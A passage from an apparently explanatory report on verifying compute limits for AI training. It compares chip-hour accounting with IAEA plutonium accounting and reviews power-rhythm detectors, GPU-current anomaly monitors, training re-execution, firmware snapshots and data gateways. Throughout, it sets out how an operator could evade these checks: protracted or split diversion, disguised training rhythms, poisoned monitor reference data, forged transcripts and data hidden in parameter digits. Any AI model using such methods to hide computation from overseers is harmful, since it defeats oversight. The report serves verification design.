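Suppose the verifier believes that utilization was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.05, and that its figure for the sweeps has a standard error of 30 per cent. (A standard error is the typical size of the difference between an estimate and the truth.) An error of 0.05 in 0.40 is one eighth, and one eighth of the 1.07 million hours allowed for the final run is about 134,000. Thirty per cent of 400,000 hours of sweeps is 120,000. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

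$$\sigma = \sqrt{134{,}000^2 + 120{,}000^2} \approx 180{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

Smaller errors hardly affect the total. Adding a 1 per cent error in the meters and a 50 per cent error in the restarts would raise it only to about 183,000. A verifier should therefore spend any spare money on utilization and sweeps rather than on better meters.

The gap of 472,000 hours is 2.6 times the standard error of 180,000 hours. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest laboratory would show a gap that large about once in 200 checks. A margin of two standard errors either way puts the unexplained hours between 112,000 and 832,000, or between 5 × 10^22 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That whole range is above the MIRI threshold for approval and below the threshold for a ban.

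The threshold for raising an alarm depends on how often the verifier is willing to accuse an honest laboratory. If it accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of checks, it should raise an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 295,000 hours. The laboratory's gap is well above that.

The alarm level is lower than the amount the verifier can reliably detect. If a laboratory hides exactly 295,000 hours, random error pushes the measured gap below the alarm level half the time. To catch it in 95 per cent of cases, the hidden amount has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

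$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 180{,}000 = 3.29 \times 180{,}000 \approx 590{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

That is 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The table gives the chance of an alarm for smaller amounts, under the same illustrative assumptions.

| Hidden chip-hours | Hidden work (FLOP) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 22,000 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 14% |
| 200,000 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 30% |
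| 295,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 50% |
| 400,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 72% |
| 590,000 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 95% |

A hidden run at MIRI's lower threshold raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 per cent, so the balance is practically useless against it. To detect such a run reliably, the verifier would need a standard error of about 6,800 hours. Even if the verifier knew the sweeps perfectly, it would have to know utilization to within a quarter of a percentage point.

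### How much an alarm proves

When few sites cheat, most alarms can be false even though each looks statistically significant. Suppose one of 100 exempt sites hides 590,000 hours. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the verifier should expect about five alarms from the 99 honest sites and will probably get one from the dishonest site. An alarm at 2.6 standard errors therefore does not mean that the laboratory is 99.5 per cent likely to be cheating.

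A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more hidden work. If false alarms are limited to 1 per cent of checks, the alarm level rises to 418,000 hours, which the laboratory's gap still exceeds. The smallest amount of hidden work that the check can reliably detect rises to 713,000 hours, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist would rather have too many alarms than too few. They reason that only a few companies can afford very large training runs, so an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with missing a violation. This argument is less convincing for scientific laboratories, which are more numerous and may have fewer people to answer an inspector's questions. Preferring too many alarms is still reasonable if an alarm leads only to further checks and nobody treats it as proof of a violation.

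The result also depends heavily on the assumed utilization of 40 per cent. At 28 per cent, the declared work would account for every metered hour. Most of the published runs examined earlier averaged between 24 and 37 per cent. If the verifier had assumed 0.30 with the same error of 0.05, the gap would have been 116,000 hours with a standard error of 266,000, and would not have raised an alarm. An error of 0.05 around 0.40 is defensible if the verifier has timed the declared code on similar chips, but much too small if the verifier is guessing about an unfamiliar laboratory.

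### The same problem in plutonium accounting

Nuclear inspectors have been doing this kind of subtraction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that civilian nuclear plants do not divert material to weapons. In plants that process powders and liquids, it compares how much material should be present with how much the operator measures. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines the difference as material unaccounted for:

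$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is the material that came in, Y is the material that went out, and PE is the stock at the end. The result is rarely zero in such plants, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to equipment or ends up in waste. The IAEA therefore combines the errors of all four terms into a standard error, σ_MUF, and tests whether measurement error can explain the difference.

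The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that both values should be about eight times smaller.

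The significant quantity for compute would be the smallest training run that the agreement needs to detect. It is harder to define than the significant quantity for plutonium because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall by two thirds in a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 95 per cent are conventional in nuclear safeguards. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) uses them for a proposed test that counts antineutrinos from a reactor. The test could detect the loss of 73 kilograms of plutonium in 90 days, about nine significant quantities, which falls short of the IAEA's detection goal. The paper notes that other IAEA devices also miss this goal on their own and that inspectors combine them. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding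 Small Modular Reactors* (2023) similarly warns against using a detected drop in reactor power as the only evidence of diversion.

The IAEA also distinguishes two ways an operator can hide a theft in its accounts. In "diversion into MUF", the operator keeps truthful records and hopes that measurement error will mask the missing material. A laboratory that leaves its language model out of the declaration does the same with chip-hours. In "diversion into D", the operator falsifies the records, and an inspector can detect this only by measuring items and comparing the results with the operator's declarations. Inflating an epoch count is a diversion of this second kind, and a better estimate of the total gap would not reveal it.

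The glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discarded waste, that an operator can adjust to produce the balance it wants. Inventing sweeps would let a developer do the same with its compute accounts.

### Why large plants defeat the method

At a large plant, measurement error can be many times larger than a significant quantity. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

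$$E = 3.29 \times \delta \times A$$

Here, δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of material that passes through the plant between inventories. The factor of 3.29 is the same as in the laboratory's calculation because it comes from the same choice of 5 and 95 per cent.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With an error of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. One significant quantity was about 0.1 per cent of the plant's yearly throughput. In 2001, according to Lyman, the IAEA still expected an error of 1 per cent.

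Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues for much stricter rules, and his paper was a draft. But the IAEA acknowledges in its own glossary that detection becomes unlikely when a plant's stock or throughput is very large. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reports that the problem persisted, although it is a press release from a group that wanted to stop the spread of such plants.

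The invented laboratory's smallest detectable diversion is 27 times the lower MIRI threshold, close to Miller's ratio for Rokkasho. If the significant quantity is instead the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the balance can detect a diversion of about a quarter of that amount, which is far better than plutonium accounting achieves at a large plant.

For a time, the IAEA adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect at each plant. Lyman reports that it later dropped this standard, and he suspects that the figures had become embarrassing. The parties to a compute agreement would also be tempted to define a worrying gap as whatever their meters can detect. They should base the amount that matters on what a model trained with that much compute could do, and state openly if accounting cannot detect it.

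An alarm can also take years to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments measured that powder with an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted opening the equipment until the dispute became public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

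A broken pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first sign of the leak came from the plant's material accounting, but only about eight months after the leak began.

The plutonium missing from these plants still existed, so engineers could find it and weigh it, but a chip-hour leaves nothing behind to measure again. If the laboratory kept poor records, nobody can establish later what its chips did in a particular week.

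### Larger programmes can hide larger runs

If the relative errors stay the same, the amount of computing a laboratory can hide grows in proportion to its total. In the example, the standard error is 9 per cent of the metered hours. The next table uses that percentage and the same mix of final run and development, and changes only the size of the programme.

| Metered A100 hours | Standard error | Smallest detectable diversion |
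|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 6,700 | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 2 million | 180,000 | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 7.5 million | 670,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20 million | 1.8 million | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

A forbidden run needs the same compute whether the programme around it is large or small, so it is easier to hide in a large one. In a programme of more than 7.5 million chip-hours, a laboratory could hide a run at the ban threshold with a better than 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. The method can detect a run at the lower threshold only in programmes of up to 75,000 chip-hours, which 2,000 chips use in a day and a half.

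An agreement that exempts scientific work must therefore limit the size of each exempt programme as well as the size of each model. Otherwise, the largest and most successful scientific projects would be the best places to hide something. A large project could earn a higher limit by allowing closer measurement. If the verifier halved the relative error, it could permit twice as many hours with the same protection.

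### Errors that many sites share

Adding up the results from many sites largely cancels random errors but leaves any bias that the sites share, as with the readings of many power sensors. According to the IAEA's glossary, an unknown part of a bias can remain even after a correction.

The estimated utilization probably contains such a bias. If the verifier tests one protein model on A100s and concludes that every laboratory with a similar model should reach 40 per cent, it will be wrong in the same direction at every site. The errors in sweeps may be more independent, since each laboratory runs its own experiments and keeps its own records. For n similar sites, the standard error of the combined gap is

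$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{n^2\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + n\,\sigma_{\text{separate}}^2}$$

The shared part grows in proportion to the number of sites, and the separate part only with its square root. For ten laboratories like the one in the example:

| Assumption about the utilization error | Standard error over ten sites | Smallest detectable total |
|---|---|---|
| Different at each site | 570,000 hours | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
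| Shared by all sites | 1.4 million hours | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

If all the errors were independent, the verifier could detect a combined diversion just below MIRI's ban threshold by summing across sites. If the sites shared a utilization error, they could together hide twice the banned amount. Checking more laboratories with the same faulty benchmark would not help. The verifier would do better to time the code separately at each site or use several benchmarks developed by different teams.

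An error in an assumption that the verifier applies to every site can also produce many false alarms at once. If the true figure for this kind of model is 30 per cent, every honest laboratory will appear to have a gap of several hundred thousand hours. If most sites exceed the alarm level together, the verifier should suspect its own assumption, though a government that controlled all of them could also have told them all to cheat.

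### Small gaps over time

An operator who knows the alarm level can stay below it by taking a little nuclear material in each period. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which the operator takes a significant quantity at once. To detect protracted diversion, the IAEA adds up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods.

Suppose the laboratory hides 100,000 hours in each of six periods of 2 million hours. The total is 600,000 hours, enough for 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but the chance of an alarm in any one period is only 14 per cent. If the errors are independent between periods, a test on the sum of the six gaps has a 39 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. If the utilization error is the same in every period, that chance is 17 per cent, only slightly higher than for a single period.

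A constant error cancels when the verifier compares a site with its own past. If a laboratory's apparent gap stays at 50,000 hours for a year and then rises to 150,000, the laboratory has changed something, whatever the correct utilization is. This comparison would not catch an operator who cheated from the beginning, because the hidden work would be part of the baseline.

Testing several kinds of data together can also help. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) simulates an enrichment plant that diverts one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium in about one shipment out of five. The plant raises its power use by 1 per cent during those shipments so that they are not noticeably late. Testing each kind of data separately worked much worse than using tests that accounted for how the measurements vary together. The equivalent for a data centre would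 be to test chip-hours, energy and completed training steps together. Even a small rise in energy use could be informative if the number of training steps did not rise with it.

More frequent balances would limit abrupt diversions. Miller calculated that weekly accounting could detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity at a large plutonium plant. Lyman objects that a full physical inventory alone takes about a week. Chip meters run automatically, so a weekly balance is much more practical in a data centre. The laboratory uses about 333,000 chip-hours a week. With a relative error of 9 per cent, the smallest diversion detectable in one week is about 98,000 chip-hours, or 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

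The verifier needs to detect a gap quickly because the hidden work could be finished quickly. 2,000 chips could complete the whole gap of 472,000 chip-hours in less than ten days, and a finished model is easy to copy and move. With a yearly balance, the verifier would discover the hidden work long after the operator had taken the model elsewhere. Weekly tests would be faster, but at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an honest site would get two or three false alarms a year. The verifier would therefore have to use a stricter level for single weeks and keep the more sensitive test for longer periods.

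### Splitting a run across sites or accounts

An operator can also split a training run across cloud accounts or sites. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a reporting limit. In the simplest version, the operator trains the model on one cloud account for a while, saves it and continues on another. Alternatively, the operator can train copies of the model at several sites at the same time and regularly exchange updates between them.

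Somebody could carry the hidden 42-billion-parameter model between sites on a portable drive, because its parameters would fill only 84 gigabytes in 16-bit format. A full checkpoint for continuing the training would be several times larger but would still fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Suppose ten exempt laboratories each hide 100,000 hours of the same run. Together they can do 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If errors are independent, the verifier should expect one or two alarms from the ten sites per round of checks, compared with one every two rounds if all the sites are honest. It could easily mistake these alarms for bad luck, especially if separate inspectors handle the sites and nobody adds up the results.

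Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies record each large workload's total operations, its speed and the data rate between its servers. A workload counts as possible training if any of these measures exceeds a set level. An algorithm then adds up a customer's possible training workloads over every time interval, including workloads at different companies, and signals that an inspection is needed if the total is too high. It adds simultaneous workloads together only if they exchange a lot of data.

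The threshold for recording a workload has to be much lower than the legal limit, or an operator could evade the limit by splitting a large run into many small ones. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest recording everything above 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of the limit. At the same ratio, enforcing MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP would mean recording runs above 10^22 FLOP, which is feasible for big sites. Enforcing the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP would mean recording runs above 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 does that much computation in about 220 hours and an eight-chip server in about 28, and many ordinary research jobs are that size.

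They argue for the method from assumptions and did not test it on real workloads. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs, and that these companies know who their customers are and share records with each other or with a regulator. The scheme would not cover an operator who uses its own chips or sets up several companies that look unrelated. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, so the method needs only to slow covert training, not prevent it.

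The main weakness they identify is decentralized training with very little communication. In the experiments they cite, four servers with eight chips each trained small language models while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual. They expect the remaining traffic to be detectable for a very large model, but if sites could train almost independently and combine their results at the end, the algorithm would have no basis for adding the sites together. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors under international agreements may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, since sites with perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run.

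To add up the gaps, somebody must also have the authority to see all of them. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator would need help from other governments to follow a run that moved abroad. An agreement could give one body the gaps from every exempt site and tell it who owns each site and who works there. That body could then apply the alarm level to each group of connected laboratories as well as to each laboratory.

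## Checks that look beyond totals

After all the subtractions, 472,000 of the invented laboratory's chip-hours remain unexplained. From totals alone, the verifier cannot tell what the chips did in those hours or confirm that the laboratory spent the other hours on a protein model. Settling either question requires other evidence, which the verifier can gather by studying how power changes from second to second, repeating parts of the declared training, or keeping a record of the data that enters and leaves the site.

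### The rhythm of training

In each step of a large training run, the chips process a batch of data at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. A step often takes about a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. When chips answer users' requests, their power draw has no common rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them.

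Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), tested whether a meter on a data centre's supply could detect this cycle. They had no measurements from a large site, so they simulated one. For training, they adapted a published model in which power falls by about 30 per cent during each exchange. They wrote their own model of inference and have not checked it against real recordings.

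The rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when one chip overheats and all the others have to wait for it. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving frequency. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out within each frame. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

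$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max\left[\sum_{j} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j}|k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L measures how much that frequency stands out. The penalty λ applies to each step up or down in frequency between frames. A slowly drifting rhythm keeps a high score. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps around, so the penalties cancel most of what following it adds to the score.

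The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at every amount of drift tested, with the alarm level set so that 1 per cent of simulated inference recordings exceeded it. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of runs without drift but only 23 per cent at a moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

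Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to disguise the rhythm. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24 per cent of the five-minute recordings, and at that setting training took 2.6 times as long. The only effective disguise was to make the amount of work vary enormously from step to step. In its strongest form, this hid 73 per cent of the recordings, but a test that combined evidence from a full day still detected 87 per cent of the runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

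The disguise made training less effective, though it did not slow the chips. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model, the disguised run needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after tuning. If the disguise had the same effect on a large model, the 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the laboratory's unexplained hours would achieve as much as about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary training.

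A regular rhythm in power draw does not prove that anyone is training a model. Three classifiers labelled five kinds of simulated non-training load as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. The loads included a power-management cycle and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. A large battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, though the simulations did not include one. The verifier could respond by placing a second meter on the chips' side of the battery.

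### Learning what declared work looks like

A verifier can also record the declared work and flag anything that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested this on a single NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. A sensor clamped around a supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was inference with a 168-million-parameter language model, plus idle periods.

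Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows, described each by 25 features of the signal, and trained an isolation forest on declared work alone. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a window as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold, and an alarm was raised when three of five consecutive windows were unusual.

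On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. In other recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows in which training was disguised, including training that ran as a second program beside inference. Two earlier classifiers, which learned from labelled examples of training, reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but according to Kimpson, their detection rates fell as low as 48 and 43 per cent against some disguised training.

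The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, so the false-alarm rate during inference is very uncertain and could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a hall with 2,000 sensors would produce about 230 false alarms an hour.

A bigger weakness is that the reference recordings come from the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the chip. Other tests did not expose the fault, because the monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary, undisguised training. A verifier would have to watch the operator make the recordings and then test the monitor with training that closely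 resembles the declared work.

The recordings also have to cover several days, because a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference recorded on other days.

### When the declared work is also training

Both studies tested for training at a site that had declared inference. A laboratory with a scientific exemption has declared training, so the verifier has to detect a second training job running alongside the permitted one. Neither study shows that its method can do this.

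The protein model itself would trigger the facility-level detector at the laboratory's hall. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that identifying which run produced a rhythm, and how large that run is, would take energy measurements, which only weakly constrain estimates of hidden computation.

The simulated site ran a few small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which hardly affected detection. But together they had only a tenth of the site's peak power, whereas a permitted scientific run might use nearly all of it. In one set of tests, the main run's share dropped to as little as a fifth and the background jobs took the rest. The detector still raised an alarm every time, but the larger background jobs could have triggered it, so the result doesn't show that the method can pick out one training run among several.

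One of the H200 experiments is more relevant, although it was designed to study cheating. Kimpson added recordings of training to the data from which the algorithm learned what declared work looks like. When training made up 7 per cent of that data, the monitor no longer flagged any part of a separate run that trained the full model. It still flagged every window of training by low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

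Nearly all the protein laboratory's reference recordings would have to be of training, so training a hidden language model might pass as declared work. The result for low-rank adaptation gives some hope that a monitor could tell different kinds of training apart, but two transformers of similar size, trained on the same chips with similar software, may produce much more similar recordings.

The rhythm could still help the verifier estimate the laboratory's true training speed. Suppose the operator declares 2 million tokens per training step, which gives 2 million steps in total. Each step would take 1.8 seconds at the slow speed implied by the declaration, or 0.96 seconds at 40 per cent utilization. A meter that could follow the cycle should be able to distinguish the two. The verifier would then know whether the declared run needed 2 million chip-hours or 1.07 million, which would remove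 much of the uncertainty about utilization.

This use of the meter is untested, and an operator could try to defeat it by alternating one step of the protein model with one step of a hidden model. The combined cycle would take about 1.8 seconds, as declared, but would contain two bursts of work instead of one. The verifier would need a clear enough signal to see both bursts.

### Repeating part of the declared run

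Re-execution gives more direct evidence about the declared model. In Shavit's proposal, the operator keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the settings, the data batches in order and a series of checkpoints. The verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the first of each pair and repeats the training steps between them. The result should nearly match the second checkpoint:

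$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here, W is the operator's set of parameters after k more steps, W′ is the verifier's, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept.

The number of segments to repeat depends on how much of the transcript might be false. If a share q of the segments is false and every false one fails the test, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

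$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the laboratory trained for two epochs and invented the other two, half the segments are false, and five checks have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent are false, it takes about 300 checks to reach a 95 per cent chance.

Suppose the laboratory saves 360 checkpoints. Each segment then takes about 3,000 chip-hours to repeat at 40 per cent utilization, so five checks would use about 1.4 per cent of the declared run's chip-hours. Three hundred checks would use more than 80 per cent, so running that many would require much shorter segments and therefore more stored checkpoints. The overhead also matters politically. Shavit expects operators to accept 1 per cent far more readily than 20 per cent.

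A verifier can repeat training steps from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A match is good evidence that the declared code and data produce the second checkpoint from the first. This check would expose a laboratory that declared a protein model but had trained a language model and had no real protein-model checkpoints to show. The verifier can also time the repeated steps. Measuring their energy use tightens the limit on hidden computation, provided the verifier knows the clock speed.

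But a match does not show when or where the original training happened. The laboratory could have trained the protein model a year earlier on other chips and used the metered hours for something else. Code padded with useless operations would also pass, because those operations don't affect the final parameters.

### Snapshots that tie the transcript to the chips

Shavit proposes connecting a transcript to particular chips with firmware that interrupts each chip at random moments and copies the model parameters in its memory. The chip records a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if the data changed but doesn't reveal the data. When inspectors later examine the chip, the operator has to supply a transcript that leads to exactly those parameters. If the copy came from an undeclared language model, the operator would have no honest transcript to match it.

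If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes at least one during t days of hidden work is

$$1-e^{-ft}$$

Shavit's examples use one snapshot every ten days. If all 2,000 chips in the laboratory's hall spent the unexplained 472,000 chip-hours on a hidden model, the run would have taken just under ten days, and about 63 per cent of the chips would have recorded a snapshot of it. Inspecting three chips at random would then find at least one of these snapshots about 95 per cent of the time.

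Snapshots could catch even a run at the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which the balance of chip-hours could hardly detect. Such a run would occupy the whole hall for only 11 hours, and about 4.5 per cent of the chips would record it. Inspectors would need to examine 66 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had recorded the run.

All these figures assume that the firmware works and that the operator can't forge a transcript. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the firmware requires. An operator with unlimited physical access might defeat those features, so inspectors would have to check the chips for damage as well as read the hashes.

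Other researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original version of the test, which was designed to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Forgery is harder to guard against under an agreement, because the cheater knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the training itself. Shavit leaves the design of a provably secure test as an open problem.

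Several rules would make forgery harder. One could require the operator to submit a hash of its settings and data order before training starts, when it can't yet know which parameters the snapshots will capture. Another could require each run to start from random parameters generated in an agreed way, so that nobody can report one long run as several short ones. The verifier could also keep some tests secret until the operator has committed to a transcript.

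### Computing noise and trade secrets

Two honest runs of the same training steps can give slightly different results. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can vary with the hardware, the software and how the chips divide the work, and the differences grow over many steps. The verifier has to accept differences of that size, so a forger can deviate by as much without failing the check.

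Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe recent progress on this problem in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Inference can already be reproduced exactly when the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together are all the same. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a large commercial model's computations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Reproducing training exactly also requires the chips to combine their results in a fixed order after every step, so success with inference doesn't show that training can be reproduced.

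Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than noise. Repeating a segment requires the model, the training data and the settings, which many developers would refuse to show a rival government. Under Shavit's proposal, the operator first hands over only hashes of these files. It later loads the files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the segment, and reports whether both checks succeeded.

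Baker and colleagues say that trusted clusters still have to be built, along with tests to detect code and data designed to deceive a partial re-execution. An exempt laboratory that trains on public protein databases may have less to hide than a commercial developer, but it could still object to revealing an unpublished design.

### A record of what enters and leaves

To make use of a hidden model, an operator usually has to get training data into the data centre and the finished model out. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every data connection into or out of the site. The verifier's equipment hashes all the data that passes through, and the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier can choose any hash and require the operator to present the matching data inside a secure facility, where a replay of the declared job can show whether it would have produced that data.

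Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The operator receives an optical copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can confirm that only correct hashes leave the site. The gateway blocks secret messages by overwriting unused fields in the data packets and releasing the packets on a fixed schedule, which prevents the operator from sending information through small changes in timing.

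The design is mainly for sites that answer customer requests, but it may suit a training laboratory better, because the laboratory has less traffic to explain. The text needed to train the hidden 42-billion-parameter language model would be roughly 3 terabytes, and the finished model would be 84 gigabytes. A protein project would need neither, so the operator would have to account for both.

An operator could try to hide one file inside another. If re-execution tolerates small differences, the last digits of the protein model's parameters can store hidden data. Two bits in each of 20 billion parameters add up to 5 gigabytes, enough for an 8-billion-parameter language model compressed to four bits per parameter. Exact re-execution would reveal the altered digits, which is another reason to solve the problem of noise in re-execution.

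Someone could also carry the data in or out on a portable drive, or send it by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and physical monitoring prevent this. They have not built the device and acknowledge that it still needs testing.

The gateway makes the results of hidden computation hard to remove from the building, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself. An operator could use thousands of chip-hours to answer a single question and send out the answer in a few bytes. The proposal therefore calls for separate checks on how much computing the site did.

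### Whether totals are worth checking

Some designers of verification systems think total FLOP is too coarse a measure to use against a determined state. Verifiers can't detect substitution from totals, and many possible rules restrict something other than quantity. Shavit gives the example of a limit on reinforcement learning for writing code, which a verifier could check only by examining the data and settings of individual runs. On this view, verifiers should focus on evidence about each job.

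The objection is right about both substitution and small violations such as distillation. Baker and colleagues accept that small uses of powerful models could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

But checking each declared job doesn't show whether the list of jobs is complete. A verifier could re-execute every run in the ledger, find that they all match, and still miss a model that the operator left out. In one of the verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose, trusted chips would therefore check both that the declared work is reproducible and that its compute adds up to the total estimated from the sensors.

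Random snapshots might do both jobs, because they sample everything the chips do. But they depend on secure firmware, while a verifier can fit power meters to chips that are already installed.

Totals also help the verifier decide which sites need the more demanding checks. At 50 per cent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.8 million A100 hours. A site whose meters recorded only 1 million hours could not have completed such a run on its own, even if everything it declared was false. The invented laboratory, with 2 million hours, would have needed nearly all its time for the run, so confirming even a modest share of its declared work would rule the run out. A site with 20 million hours could fit in 11 such runs, and the verifier would have to confirm about 90 per cent of its computing to rule out even one.

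## Who holds the records and how a check would proceed

Most of the figures a verifier needs for this accounting now come from the operator. No international agreement yet obliges a laboratory to accept a verifier's meters or to open its training records to a foreign government. Ansari, writing in April 2026, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

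### Five sources of figures

| Source | What it shows | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's documents | Parameters, tokens, epochs, trials, utilization | Operator | The operator can invent them |
| Cloud billing and performance data | Chip type, chips and hours reserved, network use, power | Cloud company | Covers only rented chips, one company at a time |
| On-chip counters | Operations, memory traffic, energy | Whoever runs the host machine | The operator can alter them |
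| Utility bills | Electricity for the whole site | Electricity company | Coarse, and omits on-site generators |
| Verifier's meters | Active hours and power for each server | Verifier | Needs access and physical protection |

Only the operator's documents give the model's size, the number of epochs and the purpose of each trial. The other sources record how the hardware was used, so they can set bounds on the declared work but can't replace the declaration.

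A utility bill is hard for an operator to falsify because another company issues it. It is too coarse to show what the chips did, but it can reveal unmetered equipment. Suppose the verifier's meters cover all the declared computing equipment and record 600 megawatt-hours at a site with a PUE of 1.2, so the bill should show about 720. If it shows 900, the verifier should look for another 180 megawatt-hours of use, perhaps by hidden servers.

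An H100's on-chip counters already record its operations, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counts, and that the chip has no sealed log. Ansari describes a tamper-resistant alternative, in which thousands of small security blocks on the chip count down an allowance as the chip computes. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough.

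Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't use the counters. A challenger sends the chip a random task, such as multiplying large matrices, and measures how long the chip takes to return the result. A chip that is busy with other work tends to return it late. Monfared and colleagues treat the delay as an indicator rather than proof. The tasks also use power and chip time.

### What cloud companies can supply

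Companies that rent out chips already record who used how many chips, of what type and for how long, for billing and fraud detection. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare these records with a developer's report. A customer that holds thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model. Multiplying the chips' peak rate by the rental time and an assumed utilization gives an approximate upper limit on the size of the run.

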